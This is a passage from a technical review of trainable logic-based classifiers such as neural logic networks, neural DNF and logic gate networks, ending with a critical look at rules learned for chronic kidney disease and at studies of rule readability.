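Soft gates have a clear advantage when the data don't already list the conditions that the rules use. A symbolic learner needs a table with columns such as "green" and "ball". If the data are photographs, a neural network must first fill in the table, and it usually needs labelled examples of each property. A soft gate can pass its gradient back to that network, so the two can train together using only the final class labels.

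*Differentiable Rule Induction from Raw Sequence Inputs* (2026) presents a system that learns rules from sequences of measurements. One part groups similar stretches of a sequence, and another learns rules about which groups occur in each class. Both parts train by gradient descent, and the system is about as accurate as other rule-based models. Training doesn't name the groups, so a person still has to work out what each one means.

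Joint training isn't always necessary. Fumanal-Idocin and Andreu-Perez tested rules on photographs of 200 kinds of bird. They first trained a network to predict 112 visible features, then trained the rules. A symbolic learner could replace the soft rules in such a system, since no gradient has to pass from the rules to the image network.

### Deep and shallow rule sets

Like the NLN, most symbolic learners connect the conditions directly to the class. Beck and Fürnkranz asked whether rules would be easier to learn with intermediate concepts, as in a deep neural network. In their example, the parity of five yes-or-no values, a flat list needs 16 rules. Eight shorter rules are enough with three intermediate concepts, such as "an odd number of the last two values are yes".

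Beck and Fürnkranz built networks of ordinary AND and OR gates in which every connection is either on or off. They trained deep and shallow versions with the same greedy method, on small batches of examples, so that any differences in the results would come from structure rather than training. The deep networks did better on both artificial and real data. However, neither matched the best rule learners, and they describe the rule learner RIPPER as "still very hard to beat" in accuracy and simplicity.

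This result is evidence against restricting the NLN to two main layers, at least for concepts that have useful parts. But more layers would make an NLN harder to read and shrink its gradients further. The greedy training of Beck and Fürnkranz avoids the latter problem.

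## Comparison with other trainable logic gates

The product gate is one of several ways to make AND and OR trainable. Most alternatives fall into two families. In weighted-sum networks, each gate is an ordinary neuron with a threshold that makes it behave like AND or OR. In gate-selecting networks, each gate has only two inputs, and training determines which logical function it applies. Both families use gradient descent, but their weights don't mean the same thing as an NLN's, and making the weights discrete causes different problems.

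### Weighted sums that act as AND or OR

The neural DNF model, which Cingillioglu and Russo introduced in 2021, has the same layout as the core of an NLN, with a layer of ANDs feeding a layer of ORs. Its inputs run from -1 for false to 1 for true. Baugh, Perreault and colleagues (2025), in *Disentangling Neural Disjunctive Normal Form Models*, give the formula for its gates:

output = tanh(Σᵢ wᵢxᵢ + β), where β = δ(max|w| − Σᵢ|wᵢ|)

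The S-shaped function tanh maps any number to a value between -1 and 1, and a positive output counts as true. The number δ is 1 for an AND gate and -1 for an OR gate. The weights determine the bias β, so training doesn't adjust it separately.

An AND gate with weights of 6 on "ball" and "green" has a bias of 6 − 12 = −6. For a green ball, the total inside tanh is 12 − 6 = 6, so the output is almost exactly 1. For a red ball, the two weights cancel and the total is −6. With δ = −1, the bias becomes +6, so either condition alone is enough. The formula gives a proper AND or OR for any number of conditions, as long as their weights are equal in size.

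Unequal weights can change what the gate computes. Each unmet requirement lowers the total by twice the size of its weight, so an AND gate fires exactly when the sizes of the unmet requirements' weights add up to less than half the largest size. Baugh and colleagues give the example of a gate with weights of -6, -2, -2, 2 and -6, where a minus sign again means the condition must be absent. The sizes add up to 18, so β = 6 − 18 = −12. When the object meets all five requirements, the total is 6. Failing one weak requirement (size 2) lowers it to 2, failing two lowers it to -2, and failing one strong requirement (size 6) lowers it to -6. The gate therefore fires when both strong requirements and at least two of the three weak ones are met.

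No single AND expresses this. The five inputs have 32 yes-or-no combinations, and the gate fires on four of them. An AND of all five covers only one of those four, while an AND of the two strong requirements covers all four but also four others on which the gate doesn't fire. An exact definition takes three rules, each with both strong requirements and a different pair of weak ones.

Baugh and colleagues call such a gate "entangled". The role of a condition with a weight of 2 depends on the other weights, so you can't tell from the weight alone whether the condition is necessary or irrelevant. Ordinary neurons are hard to read for the same reason. The formula for β limits the problem by ensuring that the condition with the largest weight is always necessary. As a result, a single entangled gate can't express "at least two of these three", although an ordinary neuron can.

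The bias can also make the gradient vanish during training. Suppose an AND gate has 30 conditions with weights of 1, and an object meets half of them. The weighted sum is 0 and the bias β is -29, so tanh receives -29, where it is practically flat. Training therefore starts with a small δ and gradually raises it to full size. With δ = 0.1, the bias is -2.9 and the slope is about 0.012, which is enough to learn from.

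### Splitting one gate into several rules

The older way to make a neural DNF model discrete is to choose a cutoff, usually the same one for the whole network. Weights smaller than the cutoff become 0 and the others become 6 or -6, where tanh is nearly at its limit. A training penalty of |w| × |6 − |w|| pushes the weights toward these values, but entangled gates are still common.

Baugh and colleagues instead split an entangled AND gate into several rules:

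1. Put every condition with at least half of the largest weight into all the rules. In the example, these are the two conditions with weights of 6 in size.
2. Among the other conditions, find the groups that the gate can do without, meaning those whose weights add up to less than half of the largest weight. Discard any group that is part of a larger one. In the example, the limit is 3 and each weak condition has a weight of 2, so each group contains one condition.
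3. Write one rule for each group, leaving out the conditions in that group.
4. Connect these rules to the OR gate with the original gate's weight, then apply a cutoff to the OR layer.

The new rules provably agree with the original AND gate on every combination of yes-or-no inputs. The table shows how many percentage points of F1 the whole network loses with each method. The last column gives the average number and length of the rules after disentangling.

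| Data set | Loss with a cutoff | Loss with disentangling | Rules × length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monk | 7.6 | 0.8 | 4.0 × 2.0 |
| Breast cancer | 5.0 | 0.3 | 5.0 × 2.3 |
| Mushroom | 31.6 | 2.9 | 3.8 × 3.0 |
| Diabetes | 3.1 | 2.1 | 27.6 × 2.0 |
| Car ratings | 12.2 | 2.7 | 25.7 × 4.4 |
| Covertype (forests) | 3.6 | 4.3 | 38.9 × 1.8 |
| *Arabidopsis* genes | 8.5 | 0.7 | 26.7 × 2.1 |
| Budding yeast genes | 15.9 | 0.7 | 48.4 × 3.1 |
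| Fission yeast genes | 14.1 | 1.3 | 21.8 × 2.9 |
| Mammal genes | 4.5 | 0.5 | 21.5 × 2.6 |

On the mushroom data, applying a cutoff to a network with a perfect score produces rules that score about 68 per cent, while disentangling keeps the score at 97 per cent. The monk problem here must be easier than monk2, since four short rules are enough to solve it.

The rules for budding yeast may explain why a cutoff does so much damage there. One gene switches on when at least two of three conditions hold, which takes three rules to express. Two gates can learn this, for example if one requires the first condition and at least one of the other two. A cutoff then either makes all of that gate's conditions necessary or drops the weak ones, and both change the definition.

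The four gene networks also allow a rough comparison with the NLN. After training on 80 per cent of the states, the NLN made no errors on the rest. The disentangled rules scored between 98.7 and 99.4 per cent in ten-fold cross-validation. The neural DNF models scored 100 per cent before they became discrete, so the rules' errors come from that conversion.

Part of the problem comes from the OR layer. Disentangling requires inputs of exactly -1 or 1, but trained AND gates often return values in between. In one example from Baugh and colleagues, an OR gate has weights of 3.43 and 1.28 on two AND gates, so its bias is 1.28. For one input, the AND gates return -0.52 (false) and 0.54 (true). The OR gate's total is about 0.19, so the class applies. When these values are replaced with -1 and 1, the total becomes -0.87 and the class no longer applies. Splitting the OR gates as well did worse than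 using a simple cutoff.

The running time of disentangling grows exponentially with the number of inputs a gate uses, and the number of rules can grow just as fast. For example, if a gate has one condition with a weight of 6 and twenty with weights of 0.28, up to ten of the weak conditions may be missing, so the gate becomes 184,756 rules, one for each choice of ten. That many rules would be useless to a reader, even if the translation were instant. Baugh and colleagues recommend removing connections before disentangling.

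Covertype is the only data set in the table where disentangling does worse than a cutoff. A small neural network supplies the conditions there, so they are not strictly yes-or-no, and the proof doesn't apply. The conditions also have no names. For tasks with several classes, the model turns only its AND gates into plain rules. The OR layer assigns class probabilities to each combination of active rules. For one patch of forest, 18 rules are active together and give the chosen class a probability of 82 per cent, but a reader can't tell what any single rule contributed.

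### Weighted Łukasiewicz logic

IBM's Logical Neural Networks also use weighted sums, but they cut off the result at 0 and 1. Their AND gate normally starts from a bias of 1 and subtracts how far each input falls below 1, multiplied by the input's weight, so a weight measures how much a condition counts. With a weight of 1/3, a missing condition lowers the output by 1/3. Weights can also be larger than 1, and such a weight can't be the probability that a condition is necessary. With a weight of 2, for example, a condition that is only half true reduces the output to 0.

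The next table gives the outputs of three kinds of AND gate, each with two strong conditions and three weak ones. The neural DNF gate has a weight of 6 for each strong condition and 2 for each weak one, and the other gates have weights of 1 and 1/3.

| Conditions missing | Neural DNF | Łukasiewicz | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.00 | 1 | 1 |
| One weak | 0.96 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| Two weak | -0.96 | 0.33 | 0.44 |
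| Three weak | -1.00 | 0 | 0.30 |
| One strong | -1.00 | 0 | 0 |

With a cutoff of 0 for the neural DNF gate and 0.5 for the others, all three gates fire in the same cases. A product gate with fractional weights can therefore be entangled too. The NLN's rounding replaces such a gate with a single AND and never splits it into several rules. Checking each decision against the data limits the resulting errors, and other rules may cover the cases that the gate loses. It looks possible to combine the two methods by splitting a fractional product gate into rules before pruning, but Baugh and colleagues tested disentangling only on neural DNF models.

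Logical Neural Networks usually start from formulas that people supply, with one neuron for each part of a formula. *Extending Logical Neural Networks using First-Order Theories* (2022) describes their inference procedure. Each neuron returns a lower and an upper bound on the truth of its part. An upward pass calculates a formula's bounds from those of its parts, and a downward pass tightens the parts' bounds using what is known about the formula.

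Suppose nothing is known about an object's colour, so "green" has the bounds 0 and 1. If a reliable source states that "green ball" is true to at least 0.95, the downward pass raises the lower bound of "green" to 0.95, because an AND with weights of 1 can't be truer than its least true condition. If other evidence limits "green" to at most 0.2, the lower bound exceeds the upper bound, which signals a contradiction. A product gate has no equivalent of these bounds, because its single number doesn't distinguish "half likely" from "unknown".

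Carrow, Erwin and colleagues (2024) apply the same logic to ordinary tables in *Neural Reasoning Networks*, and point out that Logical Neural Networks lack a method for learning a classifier from such data. Their gates allow negative weights, which stand for negated conditions as in the NLN, and normally keep the bias at 1. Each gate starts with a few randomly chosen inputs. Gradient descent trains the weights, while a second learning program proposes changes to the connections and receives a reward when the network improves. The sparse connections probably help a great deal, because small stray weights quickly add up in a Łukasiewicz AND.

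Carrow and colleagues tested their networks on 22 data sets and found their accuracy statistically similar to that of XGBoost and random forests, which both combine many decision trees. They measured accuracy by the area under the ROC curve, the chance that a model scores a random member of the class above a random non-member. Their networks have about 1,000 parameters, compared with 37,000 and 861,000 for two other interpretable neural networks, and train 43 per cent faster than those two on average.

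These networks never round their weights, so they lose no accuracy in translation, but they don't produce a short definition of the class. The program explains one prediction at a time with a single list of conditions that the example meets. To make the list, it keeps only the branches of each OR that are true for the example and drops conditions that another condition already implies.

Such a list can contain more features than are needed for the prediction. Suppose the class is "green ball or blue stick or heavy object" and the example is a heavy green ball. Two branches are true, so the explanation could read "green, ball and heavy", although either branch alone was enough. The list explains why this object belongs to the class. A reader who mistook it for the definition of the class would wrongly exclude light green balls.

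### Networks that choose a function for each gate

Petersen, Kuehne and colleagues (2022), in *Deep Differentiable Logic Gate Networks*, instead wanted classifiers that run very fast, and used logic gates because computer hardware already consists of them. Each gate in their networks takes two inputs from the layer below. Two yes-or-no inputs have four combinations, and a function can return 0 or 1 for each, so there are 2⁴ = 16 possible functions. These include AND, OR and XOR (true when exactly one input is true), as well as trivial functions such as "always true" and "copy the first input".

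To train the choice of function, Petersen and colleagues first extend all 16 to values between 0 and 1, using the same probability rules as the NLN. XOR, for example, becomes a + b − 2ab. Each gate then has 16 trainable scores z₁ to z₁₆. A formula called softmax turns the scores into probabilities that add up to 1, and the output is the average of the 16 functions weighted by these probabilities:

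output = Σᵢ pᵢfᵢ(a, b), where pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

Suppose a gate's inputs are 0.9 for "ball" and 0.2 for "green", and its probabilities are 0.6 for "ball and not green", 0.3 for AND and 0.1 for OR. During training, its output is 0.6 × 0.72 + 0.3 × 0.18 + 0.1 × 0.92, or about 0.58. After training, the gate keeps only its most probable function, so its output is 0.72.

These probabilities describe the gate's function, and no number in the network measures how much "green" matters to a concept. The program chooses unweighted connections at random before training and never changes them. A gate can learn to ignore a useless input but not to replace it, so the network uses many gates to compensate.

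To classify an image, the program divides the last layer's outputs into one group per class and chooses the class whose group has the most 1s. On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, a network of 48,000 gates is 97.7 per cent accurate and processes more than a million images per second on a single processor core. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs of ten kinds of object, accuracy rises from 51 per cent with 48,000 gates to 62 per cent with 5.12 million.

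A convolutional version from 2024 does much better. *Light Differentiable Logic Gate Networks* reports that it reaches 85 per cent accuracy on CIFAR-10 with fewer than 29 million gates. *Overcoming Kernel Redundancy for Scaling Logic Gate Networks* (2026) explains that this version uses small trees of gates as filters and applies each tree to many patches of the image.

### Why an exact circuit may not be a readable definition

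The finished network is an exact Boolean circuit, so every gate has a clear logical meaning. But a gate in the eighth layer can depend on as many as 2⁸ = 256 inputs. Its direct inputs are the outputs of other randomly connected gates, which need not correspond to any concept a person would recognise. In image networks, even the lowest-level conditions only test whether a pixel is brighter than a certain value.

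The choice of functions makes translation into rules harder still. In a four-layer CIFAR-10 network, Petersen and colleagues found that XOR and its negation were the most common functions in the last layer. Chains of XOR gates compute parity, which takes few gates but a very long list of rules. Petersen and colleagues also tried smaller sets of functions, but using all 16 always gave better accuracy.

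The final count adds another difficulty because no single gate decides the class. The RRL has the same problem. Carrow and colleagues agree that people can inspect the learned logic, but object that Petersen and colleagues offer no method for interpreting it.

Small networks of this type may be easier to follow. On monk2, a network with 72 gates is 90.9 per cent accurate, while the NLN scored 79.2 per cent on a different measure and data split. An ordinary neural network reached 100 per cent in the same test. On the adult census data, a network with 1,280 gates matches logistic regression at 84.8 per cent. The logistic regression model has 234 parameters and a weight for every feature, so it is probably still easier to interpret.

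### The gap between the soft and the discrete circuit

Choosing the most probable function for every gate can change the network's answers. Petersen and colleagues found that accuracy fell by less than 0.1 per cent on MNIST, where most gates settled on one function. *Mind the Gap* (Yousefi, Plesner and colleagues, 2025) reports drops of around 3 per cent on CIFAR-10, with almost half of the network unused. The drop was larger in deeper networks. The paper also notes that gates without internal parameters leave nothing to retrain once their functions are fixed. An NLN has an advantage here because its boundaries and biases can still adapt to the rounded weights.

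Their remedy is to train with discrete gates. At each training step, the program adds random "Gumbel" noise to the 16 scores and uses only the function with the highest noisy score. It then calculates the gradient as if the gate had used a soft mixture of the functions. This reduced the gap by 98 per cent and made training 4.5 times as fast.

Yousefi and colleagues explain the improvement by showing that the noise acts like a penalty on sharply curved regions of the loss, where a small change in the scores has a large effect. Their formula for the penalty is an approximation that becomes accurate at high values of a setting called the temperature, but the effect they want occurs at low values. The experiments are better evidence, because the measured curvature did fall as they lowered the temperature. Accuracy improved quickly only at temperatures between about 0.1 and 1.

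Kim (2026), in *Align Forward, Adapt Backward*, separates the gap between the network in training and the finished one into two parts. One comes from replacing the mixture with a single function, and the other from replacing that function's soft version with its Boolean version. Both parts disappear if training already uses the selected function on yes-or-no inputs, because the two networks are then the same.

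The list of 16 functions may itself cause problems. For any combination of inputs, exactly eight of the functions return 1. A gate that gives them all equal probability therefore returns 0.5 whatever its inputs, and passes no gradient to the layer below. *Light Differentiable Logic Gate Networks* (2025) replaces the 16 scores with four numbers, one for each row of the gate's truth table. It reports that this change makes the model four times smaller and lets it converge in 8.5 times fewer training steps.

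Rounding can produce a poor circuit even when every gate gives almost all its probability to one function. Gerlach (2026) proves this with an artificial example in *Task-Aware Discretization of Differentiable Logic Gate Networks*. Suppose a network adds up the outputs of 1,000 gates, the right total is 10, and each gate gives a probability of 0.99 to "always false" and 0.01 to "always true". The soft total is exactly 10, so the trained network is perfect. Choosing the most probable function for each gate makes every gate false, and the total drops to 0. Setting any ten gates to "always true" would give the right total, but looking at each gate's probabilities separately doesn't reveal this. Stray weights in a product gate cause the same kind of error.

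The NLN's greedy rounding guards against this by measuring the loss for every decision, which would take far too long in a network with millions of gates. Gerlach tried to estimate the effect of each choice from gradients that training already calculates. The estimates were reliable for a gate's most probable function, which usually differs little from the soft gate, but unreliable for functions that differ more. So they were useful for deciding when to fix a gate, but not which function to give it.

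Fixing gates before the end of training helped, but timing each one carefully added little. On CIFAR-10, a small network whose gates stayed soft until the end scored 64.6 per cent. Fixing each gate at a time chosen using the estimates raised this to 66.3 per cent, and fixing all the gates at once, two thirds of the way through training, raised it to 66.4 per cent.

### Smaller circuits meant for reading

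Yue and Jha adapted gate-selecting networks to tabular data and tried to keep them interpretable. The main change is that each gate also learns which two inputs to use. During training, each input is a weighted mixture of all the outputs in the layer below. After training, the gate keeps only the strongest connection for each input. *Knowledge Distillation from Neural Networks to Differentiable Logic Networks* (2026) names the networks of Petersen and colleagues as the immediate predecessor of this design.

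The inputs are conditions on measurements, such as "heavier than 10 kilograms". As in the NLN, training adjusts their boundaries. A final layer selects which gates count towards each class, and the model predicts the class with the most active gates. Each rule has at most two conditions with one layer of logic, and at most four with two layers. A reader still has to count the rules for each class, but each rule contributes one point, which is simpler than adding up the fractional weights of an RRL.

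*Learning Interpretable Differentiable Logic Networks for Time-Series Classification* (Yue and Jha, 2025) applies the method to sequences such as sensor readings. A standard program first converts each sequence into a row of summary statistics. One version uses a fixed set of 22, and another picks the 10, 20 or 40 most useful from more than 750. Yue and Jha tested the networks on 51 data sets and report competitive accuracy with little computation. The readability of the rules depends largely on these statistics, because even a short condition may be hard to understand if it uses an obscure statistic.

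Their results do not establish a single best way to train the networks. In earlier work, learning the functions and connections separately was better for classification, while learning them together was better for predicting numbers. The time-series version therefore uses an automatic search to choose between these and other settings for each data set. This may improve accuracy, but it requires training many networks to get one set of rules.

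### Rules about relations between objects

All the networks above learn from a table with one row per object and one column per feature. But some concepts depend on how objects are related. For example, we can't tell from Anna's height or age whether she is Carl's grandmother, but we can if we know that she is the mother of one of his parents. Learning rules about such relations is called inductive logic programming.

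*ANDRE* learns four rules for "X is a grandparent of Z". In one, X is the mother of some person Y, and Y is the father of Z. The others cover the remaining combinations of mothers and fathers. X, Y and Z can stand for any people, so the rules also apply to families that were not in the training data. An NLN rule about "feature 7" has no such variables.

ANDRE builds each rule from candidate statements such as "X is the mother of Y". For every candidate, it learns the probabilities that the rule includes the statement, includes its negation or leaves it out. ANDRE can therefore give a condition and its negation equal probability, which the NLN's signed weights cannot do. ANDRE also needs penalties that an NLN does not. Training penalises variables that appear in only one statement, because a rule such as "X is the mother of Y, and W is the mother of Z" does not relate X to Z.

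Its AND gate takes a weighted average in which the lowest values count most:

output = Σⱼ bⱼ exp(−sbⱼ) / Σⱼ exp(−sbⱼ)

Here bⱼ is the value of statement j after the choice to include, negate or drop it, and s controls how strongly low values dominate. With s = 10, values of 0.9 and 0.2 give 0.20, close to the minimum. Ten values of 0.9 give 0.9, while multiplying them would give 0.35. An S-shaped curve then pushes the result towards 0 or 1.

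On artificial data with uncertain conditions, accuracy fell from 92 to 76 per cent when product gates replaced these averages. This is a good reason for caution about product gates in such settings, but multiplication does worst on uncertain inputs, and most inputs to an NLN are already close to 0 or 1. In tests with some wrong labels, ANDRE recovered 9 of the 14 true rules.

ANDRE works on a table that a separate step builds from the relations. Each row assigns values to the variables, and each column records whether one candidate statement is true for those values. The table can become very large, since 100 people can fill X, Y and Z in a million ways. Other kinds of soft gates can learn from such a table, and Payani and Fekri used product gates for relational rules in 2019.

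## What a person can learn from the rules

People should be able to learn something about a subject from an NLN's rules, such as what distinguishes patients with a disease from those without it. The main medical example from Perreault and colleagues is chronic kidney disease, which has an official definition that readers can check the rules against.

The dataset, *Chronic Kidney Disease* (Rubini, Soundarapandian and Eswaran, 2015), describes 400 patients by 24 features. The patients came from one hospital in Tamil Nadu, India, over two months. Kidney specialists labelled 250 of them as having the disease and 150 as not having it, but *Machine learning for classifying chronic kidney disease and predicting creatinine levels* (Metherall, Berryman and Brennan, 2025) points out that the exact criteria are unclear.

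The five NLNs that Perreault and colleagues merged for this task had 34 rules in total. The 11 rules left after pruning classify all 400 patients correctly, and so do these four on their own:

1. IF the urine contains albumin, haemoglobin is below 14.9 grams and packed cell volume is below 48.3, THEN the patient has the disease.
2. IF the red blood cells are abnormal, haemoglobin is below 14.9 grams and packed cell volume is below 48.3, THEN the patient has the disease.
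3. IF the patient has diabetes, THEN the patient has the disease.
4. IF the red blood cells are abnormal, the pus cells are normal, blood pressure is below 77.4, sodium is below 143 and packed cell volume is above 51.3, THEN the patient has the disease.

Packed cell volume is the percentage of blood made up of red cells. A patient who meets none of the rules counts as free of the disease. The search for these four rules used all 400 patients, so their perfect score comes from the same patients used to find them. Perreault and colleagues warn that this score does not prove the rules are exact.

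### Medical knowledge or accidents of the sample

KDIGO (2024), an international body that writes kidney guidelines, defines chronic kidney disease as an abnormality of kidney structure or function that lasts more than three months. Doctors usually test for a low filtration rate, which they estimate from substances in the blood such as creatinine, and for albumin in the urine.

Rule 1 makes medical sense because it includes albumin. The direction of its blood conditions also makes sense, since failing kidneys often cause anaemia. But doctors usually diagnose anaemia below about 13 grams of haemoglobin in men and 12 in women, so many healthy people also meet the rule's limit of 14.9. The rule also doesn't account for duration. A fever or hard exercise can put albumin in the urine for a short time, and one reading per patient isn't enough to distinguish these cases from lasting damage.

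Rule 2 is plausible if the reading describes red cells in the urine, because abnormal red cells there can be a sign of kidney damage. However, 152 of the 400 patients (38%) have no such reading, according to *Detection of the chronic kidney disease using XGBoost classifier*. The NLN gives a missing reading its own weight, but the written rule leaves that weight out, so a doctor who has only the written rule can't apply it to these patients.

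Rule 3 is false in general. About one in three adults with diabetes has kidney disease, according to the US CDC's page *Chronic Kidney Disease*. In the hospital's table, every patient with diabetes has it, because the comparison group of 150 patients apparently included no one with diabetes. The program sets the rule's bias by counting, so the bias should be about 1 in this sample, but it would be about 0.33 among diabetic adults in general.

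Rule 4 looks like an accident. High blood pressure often accompanies kidney disease, but this rule requires a pressure below a limit. It also leaves a gap in the diagnosis. For a patient with abnormal red cells, low haemoglobin and no diabetes, rule 2 applies at a packed cell volume of 48, no rule applies at 50, and rule 4 may apply at 52. There is no obvious medical reason for the diagnosis to disappear and return as the volume rises.

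Such a rule may arise from fitting only a few patients. The best pairs of rules reach an F1 score of 98.99 per cent, or five errors among the 400 patients, so going from two rules to four corrects only five cases. If a rule covers five patients and all of them are ill, the true share of ill people among similar patients could still be as low as 55 per cent, at the usual 95 per cent confidence level. Even this limit is too high, because the program chose the rule for how well it fit these same patients.

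None of the four rules uses creatinine, although it is used to estimate the filtration rate, one of the two main tests. Rules that classify every patient in this table correctly can therefore omit a central part of the medical definition. Yang and Zhao (2026) show in *Reproducibility and Leakage-Controlled Evaluation of Machine-Learning Models for Chronic Kidney Disease Classification*, a re-analysis of the same patients, that other features can stand in for it. Their models were still 89 per cent accurate without any of the kidney, urine and blood-cell measurements, and 84 per cent accurate with seven features such as age and other illnesses. Labelling every patient as ill would be 62.5 per cent accurate.

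Yang and Zhao also trained models whose only input was which values were missing, and these reached an area under the ROC curve of 0.85 to 0.88, where 0.5 is guessing. Most patients in the full table are ill, but most of the 158 with complete records are healthy. An NLN can use this pattern through its weights for missing values, so part of its accuracy may come from how the hospital kept its records.

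Another objection is that predicting the disease from creatinine or albumin is circular, because doctors use the same tests to diagnose it. Hossain, Kibria and Shahriar (2026) criticise studies that do this in *Evaluating Reliability in Machine Learning Models for Early Chronic Kidney Disease Prediction*. Among the 19 studies they reviewed, those with serious problems of this kind averaged 95.5 per cent accuracy, compared with 80.2 per cent for those with none. The studies used different patients, so circularity may not explain the whole gap. The objection is serious for a tool that should detect the disease early, but it matters less when the aim is to recover the doctors' definition, because a good definition should contain exactly those tests. By that standard, rule 1 recovers part of the definition and rule 3 recovers none of it.

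Still, a doctor can quickly see what is wrong with rule 3, while XGBoost may rely on the same accident without anyone noticing. Perreault and colleagues found a more troubling case when they predicted high incomes from old census data, where some rules make the prediction depend on a person's gender or country of origin. These rules reveal a bias in the data, but they could also do harm if a bank adopted them as policy. Perreault and colleagues therefore recommend publishing the rules of any such classifier and having experts audit them.

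### Risk factors to add up

Perreault and colleagues merged five RRLs in the same way. After pruning, 13 distinct rules remained, and these also classify all 400 patients correctly. Most have a single condition, and each adds to or subtracts from a score. The table lists some of them.

| Rule | Effect on the score for disease |
|---|---|
| Creatinine at most 1.27 | -1.00 |
| Blood glucose at most 160 | -0.83 |
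| Albumin in the urine, or red blood cells not normal | +0.69 |
| Diabetes | +0.31 |
| No high blood pressure | -0.31 |
| No albumin in the urine | -0.29 |
| Haemoglobin at most 13.0 | +0.22 |
| Haemoglobin above 12.5 | -0.23 |

This model treats diabetes more sensibly, as a risk factor that other results can outweigh. It also uses creatinine. Perreault and colleagues see the two models as complementary because the RRL lists individual risk factors and the NLN finds combinations of factors that always occur with the disease in these data.

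The RRL's list is harder to use than it looks, because the same measurement can appear in more than one rule. A patient with a haemoglobin of 12.8 triggers both haemoglobin rules, which almost cancel out. Albumin appears in two of the rules above, and its effect through them depends on the red blood cells. If the cells are normal, albumin raises the score by 0.69 + 0.29 = 0.98. If they are abnormal, the third rule in the table already applies without albumin, so albumin adds only 0.29.

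*Learning Auditable Classifier Models* (2026) describes the same difficulties in three other methods that add up rules, after refitting them on five data sets. Rules about the same feature can fire together with opposite signs, or their boundaries can overlap so that their effects add up. A prediction takes more work to trace when more rules fire on the example.

### Several rule sets that fit equally well

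The two kidney models classify all 400 patients the same way but can classify new ones differently. For example, a patient might have diabetes but otherwise normal results. Rule 3 of the NLN puts this patient in the disease class. In the RRL, diabetes adds 0.31 to the score and normal creatinine alone subtracts 1.00, so the RRL would probably classify the patient as healthy. Such patients are common outside this hospital's table, and nothing in the table shows which model classifies them correctly.

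Even within a single merged NLN, four different combinations of four rules each classify every patient correctly. The combinations share three rules and differ only in the boundaries of the fourth, so at least four of the 11 rules are versions of the same rule.

Pruning keeps such near-copies because a rule with measurements, such as rule 1, always returns a little less than 1, and a copy makes up part of the difference. Rule 3 has only a yes-or-no condition, so it can return exactly 1 and a copy would not help. When Perreault and colleagues pruned the RRL by its F1 score instead, 62 rules shrank to 16, of which 13 were distinct. The number of rules a reader sees therefore depends partly on the measure used for pruning.

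Researchers call the collection of all models that are nearly as good as the best one the Rashomon set, after Akira Kurosawa's film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same event. *Efficient Exploration of the Rashomon Set of Rule Set Models* (2024) defines it for rule sets. Start with a list of candidate rules and a score f for each set S of them, where lower is better. The Rashomon set is then

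{S : f(S) ≤ θ}

for a chosen limit θ. Its size divided by the number of all possible rule sets is the Rashomon ratio, which indicates how easily a problem admits good models.

Suppose f is the error rate plus 0.01 for each rule. The four perfect kidney combinations then score 0.04 each. The two best pairs each make five errors and score 5/400 + 0.02 = 0.0325, which is slightly better. The full set of 11 rules scores 0.11. With θ = 0.04, the Rashomon set contains at least six rule sets drawn from these 11 rules alone.

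Eleven rules have only 2,047 non-empty subsets, so a computer can check them all. The RRL's 62 rules have about 4.6 × 10¹⁸, too many to check, so Perreault and colleagues pruned further instead of searching for the smallest perfect subset. Exhaustive lists are sometimes possible for larger problems, as Xin and others showed in 2022 by listing the complete Rashomon set for small decision trees.

Different rule sets can also be equally accurate. In the early tic-tac-toe test, the NLN learned "no O on the diagonal" instead of the expected "X on every square of the diagonal." Both rules are correct for finished games, and so is any mixture of them, such as an X in one corner and no O on the other two squares. Each of the three squares can use either condition, so there are eight versions of the rule for one diagonal. With two diagonals, there are 8 × 8 = 64 perfect sets of eight rules.

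These 64 sets differ on unfinished games. An empty board has no O on the diagonal, so the learned version would count it as a win for X. Someone who knows the game will prefer the version that describes what winning is, but the training data can't be used to choose between them because they contain only finished boards. Perreault and colleagues observe that alternative rules can give additional insight, but warn that different users may draw different conclusions from the same data. A reader who sees several good rule sets can at least identify the rules they share, which are less likely to result from one random start.

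### Whether shorter rules are easier to understand

Perreault and colleagues follow common practice in judging readability by the number and size of the rules. *An Algorithm for Identifying Interpretable Subgroups With Elevated Treatment Effects* (2025) treats fewer and shorter rules as more interpretable, and defines the complexity of a rule set as the total length of its rules.

The kidney models show the limits of that measure. The NLN's four rules contain 12 conditions in total. The RRL's 13 rules contain only a few more, but a reader has to use them completely differently. A count also doesn't show how much each rule matters. Of the 24 rules that an NLN learned for detecting network attacks, one covers 61 per cent of the attacks and some cover less than 1 per cent. The NLN's shortest kidney rule, a single condition about diabetes, is also the one most clearly wrong outside the sample.

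Experiments with readers only partly support the measure. Lakkaraju, Bach and Leskovec reported in 2016 that people answered questions about independent IF-THEN rules faster and more accurately than questions about an ordered rule list that was also designed to be readable. People given the independent rules also wrote better descriptions of the classes. This favours the NLN's format, in which each rule can be read separately.

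In 2019, Lage and others varied the complexity of rule sets and measured how long people took to use them. Longer rule sets slowed people down, but new intermediate concepts slowed them down more. Repeating a condition had the smallest effect. The result supports the NLN's two-layer layout, since a deeper network would define its rules through intermediate concepts. It also suggests that ten conditions with familiar names may take less effort than three whose meanings the reader has to look up.

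Fürnkranz, Kliegr and Paulheim instead studied which rules people find plausible. They collected about 3,000 judgements from online workers and found no strong preference for short rules. In some subject areas, people slightly preferred longer ones. An extra condition can make a rule sound better informed, even if it doesn't improve the prediction. The blood conditions in rule 1 may well have this effect on a doctor.

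The reader's profession matters too. *How Simple Can It Get?* (2026) tested four ways of writing financial rules, for loans and for fraud. Between 92 and 100 per cent of answers correctly identified how a given condition affected the prediction, so all four forms were easy to understand in this basic sense. Preferences differed more:

| Preferred form | Finance and risk staff | AI researchers |
|---|---|---|
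| "Directional" rule | 57% | 18% |
| Forms that use points | 29% | 72% |
| Original formula, a product of features | 14% | 10% |

Both groups worked with the same problems, so no single format suits everyone. The AI researchers liked points, which suggests that they might find an RRL's weighted rules less of a burden than finance staff would.

Plain rules may also need explanation. In *Enhancing the Interpretability of Rule-based Explanations through Information Retrieval* (2025), participants used a five-point scale to rate three presentations of a medical risk model for four patient profiles, including one that showed the model's raw rules. Ratings were significantly higher when the information was simplified, and AI experts' ratings did not differ significantly from those of other participants.

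Ratings of this kind measure what people like, which may differ from what helps them decide. *Explainable agency* (2024), a study of simple and complex explanations, acknowledges this limit, and its follow-up study had only five experts. Perreault and colleagues did not test their rules on readers. A test more useful than ratings would give doctors an NLN's kidney rules, ask them to predict the diagnosis for new patients, and check whether they notice that rule 3 is wrong.

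### When another network supplies the conditions

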